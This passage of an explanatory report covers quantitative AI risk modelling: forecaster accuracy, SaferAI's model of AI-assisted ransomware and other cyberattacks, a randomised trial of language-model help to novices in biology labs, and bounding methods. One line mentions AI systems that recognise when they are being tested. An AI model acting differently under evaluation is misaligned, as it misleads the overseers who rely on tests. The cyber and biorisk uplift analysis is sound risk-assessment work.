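| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results could have the same cause, namely that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as one surprise, they give a factor of somewhere between two and four in favour of the experts having understood AI better than the superforecasters. Multiplying each group's four figures together gives a factor of about 65, but that would be the right measure only if the results were independent.

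Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in past research. The tournament's results weaken that advice. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the superforecasters did worse on the four AI benchmarks.

This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. The questions may also have been a poor test of skill, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too, as the same participants did for green hydrogen and for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. In a separate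 survey, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecasts for 2025 had been about right on AI benchmarks and too low on revenue.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is again substantially underestimating progress. The panel is also divided. A quarter of the superforecasters expect the best AI system to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030, well above the median forecast.

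More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does affirm it, anyone who put extinction at 0.38% because she expected AGI to arrive late should raise her estimate. Someone who gave the same figure because she thinks it would be very hard to kill everyone has much less reason to change it. The tournament's medians do not show how many participants reasoned in each way.

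## AI-enabled cyberattacks: a risk model built from expert estimates

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has drawn risk maps for cyberattacks by people who use AI and put a number on every link. Cyberattacks suit this approach because they are common, so analysts have some record of how often they succeed and what they cost. Estimating how much AI adds to them still requires judgement.

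### Why a capability threshold doesn't measure risk

AI developers mostly manage the dangers of their newest systems with *capability thresholds*. A developer chooses safeguards in advance and commits to using them if tests show that a system can do something dangerous. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that these thresholds measure only the source of a risk. A developer whose system breaks into a test computer has identified a hazard, much as IARC does when it finds that a chemical causes cancer. The test doesn't show how many criminals would use the system, whom they would attack, what the victims would lose or how much harm a safeguard would prevent.

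A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems used to score AI systems, has the same limitation. Suppose the best score on a hacking benchmark rises from 20% to 55%. The damage from cybercrime may rise a lot if criminals mainly lack skill, but hardly at all if they already break into more companies than they can extort.

American aviation rules, by contrast, limit the risk itself. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage) but sets no limit on its probability.

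The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to do both risk modelling and risk estimation. Broadly, risk modelling means drawing a risk map, and risk estimation means judging how likely and severe the harm is. The Code covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify.

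### Six steps and four factors

SaferAI published its candidate in December 2025. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk from attackers who have no useful AI, called the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI of a given ability.
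6. Combine the answers by computer simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, target and attack. They range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a government unit that steals missile designs. The team favoured realistic attacks that had been common, and dropped any in which it did not expect AI to help the attacker much.

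Every scenario has the same four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts calculate the probability of success from a risk map. They took its links from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds of step. An attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario does, so the analysts use the chain rule to multiply the steps' probabilities. They decided against attack trees, the cybersecurity equivalent of fault trees, because a tree for one company's network would not represent other companies and would have needed too many estimates.

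Two benchmarks serve as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human competitors took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for rewards. The experts imagine an AI system that can solve every problem up to a certain difficulty, then estimate each factor for attackers who have it. For each factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

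A computer fits a curve to each answer and runs a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which multiplies randomly drawn values many times over to produce a distribution of annual damage. Bates's study of AI risk also used this kind of simulation, but it mixed different people's opinions, whereas here all the values in a run come from a single expert.

### Ransomware against small companies

The model that SaferAI published in most detail concerns ransomware gangs of about ten experienced people. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy the data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Without AI, the estimate is

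10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Even this baseline involves a good deal of judgement. Data on failed attacks are scarce, so the team estimated the number of attacks per gang in three ways. They got 150 a year from a gang's working capacity, 350 from past successes per person, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The second and third estimates already assume a success rate of about 10%, so the model's figures for attacks per gang and success rate are not entirely independent.

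The 6.4% success rate is the product of the probabilities of success at eleven steps. The team treated two preparatory steps as certain to succeed, so the other nine must average about 74%. If each of the nine probabilities were a tenth higher, raising the average to about 81%, the overall success rate would more than double to 15%.

Most of the damage per attack is the victim's recovery costs, which the team estimated at $650,000 from a survey of companies. The rest is ransom. The average payment is about $550,000, and 30% of victims pay, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Two sources supported the 30% figure, while a third reported that 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data. The model assigns no damage to an attack that fails at the last step, although the victim would still have to clean up after it.

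Murray and colleagues compared the ransom part of the baseline with outside data. In the baseline, the ten gangs together collect about $20 million a year. The team estimates that about 3,000 people work in the ransom trade. If they all earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, while victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. No one can check Carlsmith's premises about AI taking power this well. But the comparison tests only the product of several factors, whose errors may cancel, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage.

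The next table adds AI. For its last column, the team simulated experts by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in five different roles. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) |
| Attack spreads through the victim's network | 65% (50% to 80%) | 70% (45% to 86%) |
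| Attack disables the victim's files | 80% (60% to 90%) | 82% (69% to 93%) |
| Victim pays | 30% (15% to 50%) | 34% (12% to 63%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) |

Each change is small compared with the range around it. Multiplied together, all the changes in the table except the payment row increase the damage by about half.

The simulated total runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a most likely value of $103 million. The baseline of $102 million was calculated differently, by multiplying best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The team measured the effect of AI by comparing the average with AI to the average without it.

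### What the human experts disagreed about

Human experts estimated the effect of AI on this one model. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated alone, discussed their estimates in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then estimated again. Each had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, along with ranges and reasons.

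The experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of gangs, than on probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A success rate of 6.4% can rise at most about 16-fold, while the number of gangs or attacks has no such ceiling.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the spread of their estimates. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware trade isn't technical, since one established group, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without joining a group. AI could allow more attacks by taking over much of the slow technical work, but gangs might not want the extra attention. The experts also doubted whether a system good at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

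A higher benchmark score wouldn't settle these disputes, because none of them is about how well AI solves hacking problems. The team admits that neither benchmark is a good guide to ransom negotiations. It used Cybench for that step because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, which may be relevant to how well a gang can encrypt files.

Some answers also seemed careless. Experts who respect the others' judgment should give a wider range when their estimate is far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The nine experts are weighted equally, so each supplies a ninth of the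 simulation's runs, including any who answered carelessly.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were sometimes up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if the estimates for gangs, attacks and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. In the full comparison, the increase in risk that human experts expected from AI was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

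The simulated experts were also more confident than the humans. Their answers varied less, and their uncertainty did not grow steadily with the imagined AI's capability, whereas the humans' did. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder problem would help attackers less, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The five roles share one underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence, as is the agreement among 241 language models about the risk of extinction.

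### Added risk in seven scenarios out of nine

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was for the amateur who diverts invoice payments, because AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. AI that could solve every problem on both benchmarks raised the expected damage further.

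The team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to be of little use, so seven out of nine is not the share of cyberattacks that AI makes worse. For the other eight models, simulated experts made all the estimates of AI's effect, and one human specialist checked their answers for implausible values.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable governments. In both, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts explained that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. But part of the fall comes from the way they stated their ranges. For quantities, the simulation uses a curve whose average is

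(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anything from 2 to 100. Its average is then about 24. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average drops to about 11. The estimate has more than halved, although nobody has claimed that AI reduces anything. The team noticed that its simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way, and that this lowered some factors in other scenarios too.

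The fall in espionage is also hard to believe given Anthropic's 2025 account, cited in the paper, of the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Those attackers may have been less capable than the government unit in the scenario, but they evidently found AI useful.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. The Reactor Safety Study was also more useful for ranking accident paths than for its total. The ranking is less reliable here, though, because the narrowed ranges affected some scenarios and factors more than others. Even if the numbers are wrong, stating them has a modest benefit, because a critic can object to the 200 attacks or to the 30% of victims who pay. That would be impossible if the paper had only called the risk "significant".

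### Criticisms from a workshop in 2026

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote it, as did people who have proposed competing methods, so some of the criticism comes from the developers themselves.

The paper criticizes most current models for treating their parameters as independent, which it calls "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others. SaferAI's model partly allows for this, because experts estimate each step for the same level of AI ability and assume that the previous step succeeded. Assuming only that the previous step succeeded is enough if an attacker must complete all the earlier steps to reach that step. But SaferAI's steps need not follow the order of the attack, and an attacker may repeat some of them, so this condition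 may not hold.

As with Carlsmith's premises, an unknown that several links share can also raise the product. Suppose an attack has six links, and nobody is sure how useful AI will be. Each link might have a probability of 50% or 90%, with an even chance of each, so the average is 70%. If the links vary separately, the expected success rate is

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

If AI turns out to be useful on every link or on none, it is

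½ × 0.5⁶ + ½ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 27%

The chance of the worst outcome, a success rate of 53%, rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2. Drawing all of a run's values from one expert captures the difference between a pessimist and an optimist, but not the possibility that one expert is wrong about several links for the same reason. Such connections are hard to include because ten factors have 45 pairs, and somebody would have to estimate how closely each pair is related.

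Workshop participants also worried about completeness. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so participants suggested that totals from such models may be lower bounds. This is a problem for regulators, who need an upper bound to judge whether a system is safe enough.

But the total is a lower bound only if the estimate for each scenario is sound, and several of SaferAI's assumptions push the estimates up. SaferAI assumes that attackers can use the AI without restriction, despite any safeguards, and that defenders don't respond to the new threat. Adding up the nine scenarios could also count some harm twice. For example, the scenario about criminals who sell stolen passwords includes the cost of ransomware attacks by their customers, which may overlap with the ransomware scenarios. The sum could therefore be too high or too low.

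The hardest problem is that analysts have almost no outcomes against which to test the models. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict have not happened. Ordinary cybercrime offers more data, and Murray and colleagues point out that analysts could check a predicted tenfold rise in damage against the annual figures. A 50% rise, however, could go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations. Worldwide ransom payments fell by about 36% in 2024, and in one survey the average recovery cost fell by 46% the year after. Incident records also seldom note whether the attacker used AI, and as more attackers adopt it, there will be fewer attacks without AI to use for comparison.

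The workshop's suggestions were more limited. Analysts can vary each input to see how much an error in it would change the answer, though this doesn't show which inputs are wrong. They can also test single links with controlled experiments that give some people access to AI and others none.

### Bayesian networks and bands

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain events or quantities. Each event or quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of those that point to it. SaferAI's model is technically a simple Bayesian network. Krystal Jackson and colleagues have proposed a fuller one for cyber threats, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares with SaferAI's. Their network represents the wider system, including defences, rather than one type of attack, and estimates the probability that the threat crosses a limit set by regulators.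 A high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

The advantage is that the network shows dependence explicitly. In the example with six links, an analyst would add a box for how useful AI is to attackers, with an arrow to every link. The network would then give 27% instead of 12%. Evidence that AI had helped with the first link would also raise the probabilities of the other five, because it would make it more likely that AI is useful to attackers in general.

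A more detailed Bayesian network requires more judgements from experts, and with so little data, these may simply be guesses. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, even though attackers and defenders constantly react to each other.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact probabilities. Their method, as Murray and colleagues describe it, puts likelihoods into bands that each span orders of magnitude, and combines them with levels of severity that run from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood comes from three links:

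P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Suppose the capability certainly exists, the probability of misuse is between 10% and 100%, and the probability of harm given misuse is between 1% and 10%. The overall probability of harm is then between 0.1% and 10%. That range spans a factor of 100, while each of the two input ranges spans a factor of 10. Probability bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but the uncertainty still grows with each uncertain step in the path.

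This method does more than SaferAI's to find every hazard. The assessor goes through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, looking for hazards in each. Murray and colleagues reply that this is systematic but may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

The three approaches suit different decisions. Bands are enough to screen a long list of hazards. SaferAI's factors show where a particular attack could be made harder, and a Bayesian network is the best of the three when several links share a cause. None is yet reliable enough for a regulator to determine whether expected damage is above or below $1 billion a year.

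### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

The October 2025 results depended on a rough conversion from benchmark scores to AI ability. The best published result on BountyBench came from an OpenAI system that had found five of the flaws. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking of 47 flaws from easiest to hardest. The team added the five ranks to get 113 and, since the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. The system had found two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

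The team thought this setting probably underestimated the best AI of the time, because the public leaderboard lacked results for newer systems. Another year of progress has made it more out of date. Leading systems' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% in February 2025 to 55% by October. At that pace they would solve all the puzzles by about August 2026, though scores seldom rise in a straight line. Workshop participants' concerns included this kind of saturation, where a test becomes too easy to measure further progress, and AI systems that recognise when they are being tested.

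The "saturated" setting, in which AI can solve everything on both benchmarks, is probably the closer guide to the AI of late 2026. In this setting, the simulated experts' most likely figure for ransomware against small companies rises from $103 million to $196 million a year, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. This setting is also the top of the model's scale, so an AI system that can only just solve the hardest problem gets the same estimate as one that could do far more.

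Harder tests would extend the scale. Workshop participants welcomed more open-ended ones, such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute, which are closer to real conditions than a set of separate puzzles. But the experts would then have to estimate again what a good result on the new test means for the number of gangs and attacks and the size of the ransom.

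## A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory: measuring one link

The 2026 workshop on AI risk models suggested testing single links by experiment. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had run such an experiment a year earlier. It tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, which is one link in the risk that AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

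### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials and received no instructions on how to do the tasks. The main outcome measured was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

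An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ only by chance and in their access to AI. If people had chosen their own groups, the keenest might all have chosen AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

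The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick a more striking one afterwards. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks.

### Nine completions

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change such a result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

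The researchers had planned for many more completions. Their pilot work suggested rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they observed, a trial of the same size had much less power to detect a difference. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

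Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting the doubling would require about 440 people in each group.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The test gave a p-value of 0.76, which means that if AI made no difference, 76% of such trials would produce a result at least this favourable to AI. The 76% is not the probability that AI makes no difference.

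The trial still excludes some effects, such as a rise of 20 percentage points in completion, at least for these models, tasks and people. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the effect of AI between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 7. The ratio of the two completion rates is less certain than the difference between them because both rates are low. A rise from 3% to 7%, for instance, is only four points but more than doubles the number of people who succeed.

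### Signs of help on single tasks

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They had not planned this analysis before seeing the data, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The best guess is that AI helps modestly, but it may make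 no difference or do slight harm.

For the core sequence of three tasks, the same model estimates that AI makes a person 1.32 times as likely to succeed (0.69 to 2.35). Cubing the 1.42 for a single task would wrongly give 2.9, partly because success on one task is related to success on another. In the internet group, 55% grew the cells, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, but 6.6% completed all three. Part of the gap comes from a rule that only people who had grown the cells could try to produce the virus. Skill probably explains much of the rest. Of the roughly nine people in that group who produced the virus, five had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group.

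The effect of AI looks much larger in tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another trial that reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier laboratory trials had only eight and ten participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing estimates from such different kinds of study. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, and a person with a correct answer may still fail in the laboratory, so 4.16 is not the right number for the laboratory link.

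### One link on a longer map

In very general terms, a map of AI-assisted biological harm has at least six links.

| Link | What the trial covered |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to cause mass harm | Nothing; the participants were paid volunteers |
| They obtain money, premises and materials | Nothing; the researchers provided everything |
| They can do the laboratory work | The effect of AI on beginners, using harmless stand-ins |
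| They complete the later steps towards an attack | Nothing |
| Safeguards fail to stop them | Nothing; the AI classifiers were off and nobody had to order materials |
| The response fails to contain the outbreak | Nothing |

The trial measures even the third link only partly. Its tasks were easier than a real attempt because the participants never had to combine them into one project and the virus they made is simpler than influenza. But a determined person could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

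Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI help with a few steps leaves the whole chain very unlikely, because many other steps remain difficult. That may be right, but if AI doubles the probability of one step and leaves the others unchanged, it doubles the probability of the whole chain, however small that was.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people with a motive for such an attack rarely have the expertise and resources to carry it out. The students in the trial might therefore be more capable than a typical person with that motive. AI could matter most by making it more common for people to have both the motive and the means.

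The trial also provides little evidence about people who aren't beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that organised groups can pool their skills, that insiders can bypass checks, and that states already have much of the ability AI might offer. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it directly addressed only one threat model, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

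### Forecasting the same harm under different assumptions

Estimating the other links requires judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts by 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached a stated level of ability.

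| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A conditional forecast like this can isolate one link because the other links cancel out. Suppose the laboratory link has a probability of L₀ without the new ability and L₁ with it, and the rest of the path has a probability of q. Then the risk changes by a factor of

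(q × L₁) / (q × L₀) = L₁ / L₀

and an expert can estimate that factor without knowing q. But this works only if q stays the same and there are no other paths. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists will probably imagine it being better at other things as well, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect several links.

The experts also gave a lower risk for AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza than for AI that does well on a test, even though the first is a much greater change. A good test score, however, might also suggest help with more dangerous viruses. Comparing the last two rows is more useful, because they assume the same AI ability and differ only in the safeguards. The experts judged that the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk.

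The institute later used Active Site's trial itself as the condition. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about an outbreak in 2028 that people cause, deliberately or by accident (such as an escape of modified influenza), and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. They asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave various results. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A simple formula roughly fits all three answers:

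risk ≈ 0.2% + (completion rate / 50)

At a completion rate of 5%, the second term is 0.1%. On this reading, the forecasters thought that about two thirds of the risk had nothing to do with how well beginners do these tasks. A gain of seven points, the most that the trial allows, would add only about 0.14 percentage points to the risk. Before the results, the middle half of the forecasters' own estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, so most of their disagreement must have concerned other links. (That matters when choosing which link to measure next.)

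The forecasters' answers are not entirely consistent. Before the trial ended, their median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed, and their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3%. Someone who expected 27% should not have found a later result of 25% very alarming, yet the median risk estimate more than doubled when forecasters supposed that result. Medians for different questions can reflect different people's views, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

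Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, though the respondents had seen one another's estimates as well as the results.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model to make the conversion. It estimates that if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. (A version titled *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.15% and 1.0%.) Hong and colleagues' counts are hard to reconcile with a gain of ten percentage points even on easier tasks, so the AI of mid-2025 had probably not brought about that scenario.

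### How the measurement goes out of date

Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to Righetti, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The 6.6% figure for people without AI should remain useful for some time, because beginners' skills change slowly. The estimate of AI's effect will become outdated much faster, and how fast depends on what held the participants back.

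Newer models could help a great deal if the main obstacle was bad advice, but they won't help much if it was poor manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Their chart shows that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, likewise argue that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection.

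The figure of 1.42 is therefore probably too low for the AI of late 2026, but only another trial could show by how much, because accurate advice does not guarantee that people complete the task. Forecasts are a poor substitute for a trial. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but forecasters had just overestimated what AI would do in the laboratory. Most participants in the institute's 2025 study had underestimated AI's progress on tests. They expected it to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

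No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of written planning that produced no statistically significant result, and says the developer's laboratory trials are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark that tests the AI alone, with no beginner at the bench, on 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data.

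Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since four people worked on it for over a year. He also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. That seems right, because a trial can only test models that people already have, and a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it.

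The other links also change. Homeland Security Newswire lists a November 2026 report that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. If those rules work, a better AI model could make a beginner more capable in the laboratory even as the whole path became less likely.

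## Setting bounds when links are unmeasured

Most links on most risk maps will never be tested in a trial like Active Site's. Without measurements, an analyst can still use what little she knows to set a *bound*, a value that the probability can't exceed, or can't fall below, under stated assumptions. The factory's solvent map can illustrate several ways of finding one.

### A range for each link

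With 0.5 on each of its five links, the solvent path had a probability of 3.1%. Perhaps the analyst won't commit herself to 0.5, but will say that each link, given the earlier ones, has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The path is least probable if every link is at the bottom of its range and most probable if every link is at the top:

- lowest: 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%
- highest: 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

This is *interval arithmetic*, which means calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. It still works when the links depend on each other, because the ranges are for conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires.

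The top of the final range is 69 times the bottom, although for each link the ratio is only 2.3. If tests of the wall then settle link 2 at 0.5, the range becomes

- lowest: 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.4%
- highest: 0.5 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 12%

and the ratio falls to 30. Settling any other link would have cut the ratio by the same factor, since all five had the same range. When the ranges differ, the best link to measure is the one with the largest ratio between its ends. A link between 0.001 and 0.1 looks narrower than one between 0.3 and 0.7, but it contributes a factor of 100 to the uncertainty.

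A computer simulation that drew each link's probability at random from between 0.3 and 0.7 would give a narrower range, with about 90% of its results between roughly 1% and 7%. But this assumes that all values in the range are equally likely and that the links' values are unrelated, and the analyst claimed neither. If the factory is badly run, several links could be near 0.7 together.

Interval arithmetic can give too wide a range when a formula uses the same uncertain number more than once, as Ferson and colleagues describe in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004). For example, if two independent failures have probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one happens is a + b − ab. If a and b both lie between 0.3 and 0.7, calculating term by term gives a range from 0.11 to 1.31, even though a probability can't exceed 1. This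 happens because the calculation treats a as low in one place and high in another. Rewriting the formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which uses each number once, gives the correct range of 0.51 to 0.91.

Two numbers can bound the probability of an event, but a quantity that varies from one accident to the next, such as how many people fall ill, needs two curves, together called a *probability box* or p-box. Each curve gives, for every number of people, the probability that an accident makes that many ill or fewer. An analyst with good records could draw a single curve, but one with poor records draws two and claims only that the true curve lies between them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews ways to draw a p-box. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) gives the example of a bell curve whose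 average could be anything from −1 to 1 and whose standard deviation anything from 1 to 2.

A useful p-box needs very little information. If the analyst knows only that completing the solvent path would make 50 people ill on average, then at most one such accident in ten can make 500 or more ill, since otherwise those accidents alone would push the average above 50. Multiplying this 10% by the path's highest probability, 17% a year, gives at most a 1.7% chance a year of an accident that large. If she also knows that the standard deviation is 50, Chebyshev's inequality cuts the 10% to about 1.2%, and the 1.7% to about 0.2%. More information brings the p-box's two curves closer together, and *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) explains that they become a single curve when the information is complete.

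The results are only as good as the ranges that go in, and people's ranges are usually too narrow. If each of the five had an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the misses were unrelated, all five would be right only 33% of the time. (The average of 50 is no safer, because nobody has records of a poisoning that hasn't happened.)

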